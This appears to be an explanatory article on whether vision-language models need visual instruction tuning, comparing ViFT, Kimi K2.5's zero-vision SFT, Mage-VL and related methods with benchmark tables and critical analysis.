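A visual instruction example teaches a model both to read an image and to carry out a task. If a model could learn to read images from captions and to carry out tasks from text, developers wouldn't need such examples, which are harder to produce than either captions or text. This is plausible because 1,000 examples written by GPT-4 were enough to change how a Vision-Flan model answered, which suggests that the backbone already had much of the ability.

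### Learning from captions and text separately

In *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose visual instruction-free fine-tuning (ViFT). They joined a SigLIP encoder to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained the model on two kinds of data.

- **Captions (about 2.7 million).** One million come from the web. Most of the others were written by GPT-4V, while Qwen2-VL-7B described images such as charts, tables and documents.
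- **Text instructions.** The requests come from collections such as FLAN and OpenHermes, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the answers.

After this training, the model usually described the image, whatever the question. When asked how many objects would remain after removing certain cubes from a picture, it listed the shapes in the picture. When asked the same question without the picture, it made up numbers and did the subtraction. ViFT combines the two behaviours when the model is used.

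1. Run the model on the question q alone and keep the internal vectors for its tokens, h(q).
2. Run it on the image v and the question together, and keep the vectors for the same tokens, h(v, q).
3. In the upper half of the backbone's layers, replace these vectors with a weighted sum, h′ = α · h(v, q) + β · h(q).
4. Generate the answer as usual.

For visual reasoning, α is 1 and β is 0.1. If one number in a vector is 2.0 with the image and 3.0 without it, the combined number is 2.3. The extra pass makes a 25-token answer about 8% slower but barely slows a 400-token answer.

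The next table compares ViFT with two models trained with ordinary visual instruction tuning. The first three tests cover mathematics and other reasoning about images.

| Model | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViFT | 49.2 | 34.8 | 24.0 | 82.2 |
| ViFT with 200,000 simple visual questions | 55.4 | 35.4 | 20.5 | – |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 58.3 | 31.0 | 18.1 | 81.0 |
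| Qwen2-VL-7B | 58.9 | 30.5 | 17.7 | 70.1 |

ViFT did better on three of the four tests with far fewer images, but its newer backbone may explain some of the lead in mathematics. Its MathVision score also ranged from 16.4 to 24.0 across seven choices of which layers use the combined vectors, and the main results use the best choice. Adding simple visual questions raised the MathVista score and lowered the MathVision score, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the questions' short answers.

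The researchers also compared the effect of adding more of ViFT's data with that of adding more visual instruction data from LLaVA and two similar collections. The MathVista score rose quickly and then levelled off with visual instructions, but kept rising with ViFT's data. They suggest that existing visual instructions mainly teach a superficial style. But ViFT's captions cover charts, tables and geometry, which MathVista tests, so the subject matter may explain part of the difference.

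Without the combined vectors, ViFT's score fell from 49.2 to 46.1 on MathVista and from 82.2 to 59.1 on LLaVA-Bench. Training on captions and text had left the model with much the same fault as BLIP-2, which described images when users wanted something else. ViFT therefore replaces visual instructions with a correction at run time, for a model built by joining separate parts. The correction is sensitive to its settings. The model only describes the image when β is 0, and it produces random strings when β is 0.4.

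Whether ViFT avoids visual instructions depends on how they are defined. Liu and colleagues don't count captions as visual instructions, but they pair each one with a request for a description. LLaVA's and MiniGPT-4's instruction data included examples of this kind. *Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following* goes further, replacing text instructions with a learned vector during training. But it starts from a model that can already follow instructions, so it can't show that the earlier tuning was unnecessary.

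### Zero-vision SFT in Kimi K2.5

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an open model of about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its developers introduced zero-vision SFT, which is supervised fine-tuning on text alone for a model already trained on images.

K2.5 has the usual encoder, connector and backbone, but its developers trained the encoder and backbone together on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. They chose this approach after experiments that introduced images at different points in pretraining. Images made up 10% of the data from the start, 20% from the halfway point or 50% in the last fifth, so the total amount of visual data was the same in each experiment.

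| Images introduced | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 43.8 | 65.7 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway | 40.7 | 64.1 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| In the last fifth | 39.0 | 61.5 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

Adding images early gave the best image results and barely reduced text ability. K2.5 itself added them later. Its joint training began from a late version of Kimi K2, a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, so images came in about halfway through the combined training.

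K2.5's developers wanted it to solve visual problems with tools, for example by enlarging part of an image. Pretrained models don't do this naturally, so they are usually fine-tuned on worked visual examples that people have written or obtained through careful prompting. The K2.5 team considered such examples too limited because they often involve only simple diagrams and operations like cropping and rotating.

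Good text examples are easier to find, so the team used only those and had the model handle images by writing Python code. To estimate an object's size, for instance, the model can convert the image to black and white and count the pixels. According to the report, the ability carried over to locating objects, counting them and reading text.

In preliminary experiments, the team found that adding human-designed visual examples at this stage hurt generalization. Fine-tuning on text and images together gave "much worse" results on visual tasks that use tools. The report gives no figures for these findings. The team suggests that a lack of high-quality visual data may have been the cause. If so, the result is only weak evidence against using better examples.

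### Joint reinforcement learning

After zero-vision SFT, K2.5 sometimes ignored images. To correct this, its developers trained it with reinforcement learning on three kinds of task that need the image: locating and counting objects, reading charts and documents, and solving science and mathematics problems. They removed problems that didn't require the image, so the model couldn't earn a reward from the text alone.

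For each problem, the model writes K responses, and a program or another model gives each one a reward r. Training makes a response more or less likely according to

advantage = r − r̄

where r̄ is the average reward of the K responses. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful response has an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. If every response fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

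Some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning is useful when a model rarely succeeds without it. If a model solves a problem by using a tool in one attempt out of 1,000, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8%. If fine-tuning raises its success rate to 20%, that chance becomes 83%. Zero-vision SFT only has to make useful attempts common enough for reinforcement learning to improve them.

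K2.5's scores on four visual benchmarks rose as visual reinforcement learning continued, and its text scores improved too. It went from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B, by contrast, lost 12 points on MMLU during visual instruction tuning. The K2.5 report doesn't compare visual reinforcement learning with the same amount of training on text problems, which might have helped as much or more.

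The developers then trained K2.5 on text and visual problems together, grouping them by ability, such as reasoning or coding, instead of by type of input. They also fine-tuned the model further on its own successful solutions to visual problems. Each of these examples has an image, an instruction and a response, so K2.5 did receive supervised fine-tuning on images, but at a later stage. The results suggest that developers can start post-training without visual demonstrations if the model has had long joint training, but not that they can leave out visual tasks altogether.

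### The Mage-VL comparison

Microsoft's Mage team tested a similar idea on much smaller models without K2.5's long joint pretraining. *Mage-VL* compares two training sequences that start with the same image data, taken from a small version of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's recipe.

- **Visual SFT:** train on the image data, then on visual instructions, then use reinforcement learning.
- **Zero-vision SFT:** train on the image data mixed with text-only mathematics and code instructions, then use reinforcement learning. The text instructions have the same token budget as the visual instructions they replace.

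The next table gives average scores on 24 benchmarks with images. The overall average also includes one test of diagrams and one of counting.

| Training | General questions (9) | Reasoning (9) | Text and charts (4) | All 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only SFT | 61.28 | 31.64 | 55.44 | 48.41 |
| Text-only SFT, then reinforcement learning | 64.37 | 41.33 | 59.43 | 54.28 |
| Visual SFT, then reinforcement learning | 63.73 | 33.42 | 49.92 | 48.96 |

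With text-only SFT, the final model scored higher on 19 of the 24 benchmarks and reached its best result in about half as many reinforcement learning steps (2,175 instead of 4,415). The Mage team attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, arguing that visual SFT damages the reasoning ability the backbone learned from text, which limits what reinforcement learning can achieve afterwards.

The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, because it includes no text-only benchmarks. It also changes two things at once, since the winning model was trained without visual SFT and with extra mathematics and code instructions. The nine reasoning tests account for more than half of its total lead, and the added text could have raised those scores even if the team had kept the visual instructions. A third model trained on both the visual instructions and the added text would help separate the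 effects.

The score for visual SFT before reinforcement learning is also missing. Without it, we can't tell whether visual SFT produced a weaker model from the start or one that reinforcement learning couldn't improve much.

Visual SFT kept an advantage on some tests of ordinary scenes. On RealWorldQA, which asks about real-world photographs, the model with visual SFT scored 62.74 and the model without it scored 55.69. Reinforcement learning had lowered the second model's score from 59.08.

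Even so, text-only SFT produced a model that could answer many kinds of questions about images, scoring 81.10 on MMBench before any reinforcement learning. For models joined from separate parts, this is better evidence than ViFT that instructions learned from text can transfer to images without a special method at run time. The Mage team's main model, the released Mage-VL, used visual instruction tuning and no reinforcement learning, but the team plans to try zero-vision SFT in future versions.

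The released model's results are narrower evidence that captions can replace some visual instructions. Its long-video training data had only detailed captions, with no questions and answers, yet it scored 68.7 on MLVU, a test of long-video understanding, compared with 61.5 for Qwen3-VL-4B. It was also trained on instructions about images and short videos, so it may have learned how to answer questions from those and to understand long videos from the captions.

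### Reinforcement learning in place of visual SFT

Reinforcement learning can also replace visual supervised fine-tuning when developers adapt a model to a narrow task. In *Visual-RFT++* (2026), reinforcement learning with a few hundred examples raised accuracy on fine-grained classification, such as telling similar species apart, by 24.3 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 4.3 points. Classification suits reinforcement learning because a label is easy to check, whereas a detailed description or a piece of advice has no single right answer to compare with.

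Tool use is harder to learn from rewards because the model has to try a tool before it can earn a reward for using it. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier systems that learned from demonstrations, rewards, or demonstrations followed by rewards. Its method, ToolsRL, first rewards the model for using each tool properly, then trains it to answer questions. This avoids writing demonstrations, but someone still has to design a reward for each tool.

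These methods remove the example responses from training but keep the images and instructions. A visual question with a checkable answer can serve as an SFT example or as a reinforcement learning problem, and many existing datasets could be used for either. Training without visual SFT therefore still requires collecting good questions about images.

### Visual teaching before fine-tuning

Visual teaching may also have moved to earlier training stages. K2.5's pretraining data include captions, documents, object locations, videos, and human demonstrations of how to operate software from screenshots. They also include science and mathematics problems, some of which the developers made by turning other material into questions. A model trained on such data has already learned from many examples of what to do with an image, even if its SFT data contain none.

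This makes K2.5 weak evidence that a model can learn visual tasks from captions and text alone. A more direct test would remove the questions and demonstrations from pretraining, keep the captions, and then apply zero-vision SFT. The K2.5 report doesn't include such a test. The Mage comparison is more similar to it, but its image data come from an existing recipe and may include more than captions.

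ViFT is linked to visual instruction tuning less directly, through its captions. Qwen2-VL-7B wrote some of them, and it had itself been trained on visual instruction data. It may have learned from that data which details of a chart or document are worth reporting.

### Recent models that still use visual SFT

Other developers still use images in supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3-VL's developers did so even after long joint training on text and images, though this doesn't prove that fine-tuning on images is necessary.

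In October 2026, NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used two stages of SFT to turn a text-only model into a vision-language model, then trained it with reinforcement learning and on the outputs of specialised teacher models. Because the model had no joint pretraining on images and text, it had to learn during SFT how to use images as well as how to respond.

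Visual instruction data can also protect abilities a model already has. *StepX-Edge* (2026) describes a small model that reads app screens on a user's device. Its developers included general visual instruction data, including LLaVA's, as about 10% to 15% of one fine-tuning stage to keep the specialised training from weakening the model's ability to follow other instructions.

It isn't clear whether Moonshot AI still uses zero-vision SFT. Kimi (2026) mentions an SFT stage in its July announcement of Kimi K3, K2.5's much larger successor, but doesn't specify whether the data include images.

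### Refusals and faithfulness without visual instructions

The evidence for dropping visual SFT comes mostly from tests of reasoning, reading and general knowledge. None of the three main studies reports how often its model refuses harmful requests, with or without an image.

Text-only SFT could help or hurt refusals. It avoids the compliance bias that visual instruction data may teach, but Zong and colleagues' text-only safety examples barely helped LLaVA-1.5 refuse harmful requests written inside images. A model with long joint training might apply refusals learned from text to images more reliably. Developers could check this by running the same safety tests before and after zero-vision SFT.

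There is slightly more evidence on faithfulness. The finished K2.5 scored 87.0 on MMVP, which tests models on pairs of similar pictures, compared with 84.3 for the largest Qwen3-VL, so K2.5 clearly uses images. But that score comes after reinforcement learning, and the model's tendency to ignore images after zero-vision SFT suggests that text-only tuning would not have been enough. MMVP also doesn't measure how often a model invents details in a long description.

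ViFT could strengthen language priors because it adds vectors computed without the image to those computed with it. In one published example, a user asked for the surface area of a cylinder in a diagram. ViFT's answer first described a circle, five labelled points and two angles, all unrelated to the problem, before using the correct formula. One example can't establish a pattern, but measuring CHAIR at several values of β would show whether the added vectors increase hallucination.
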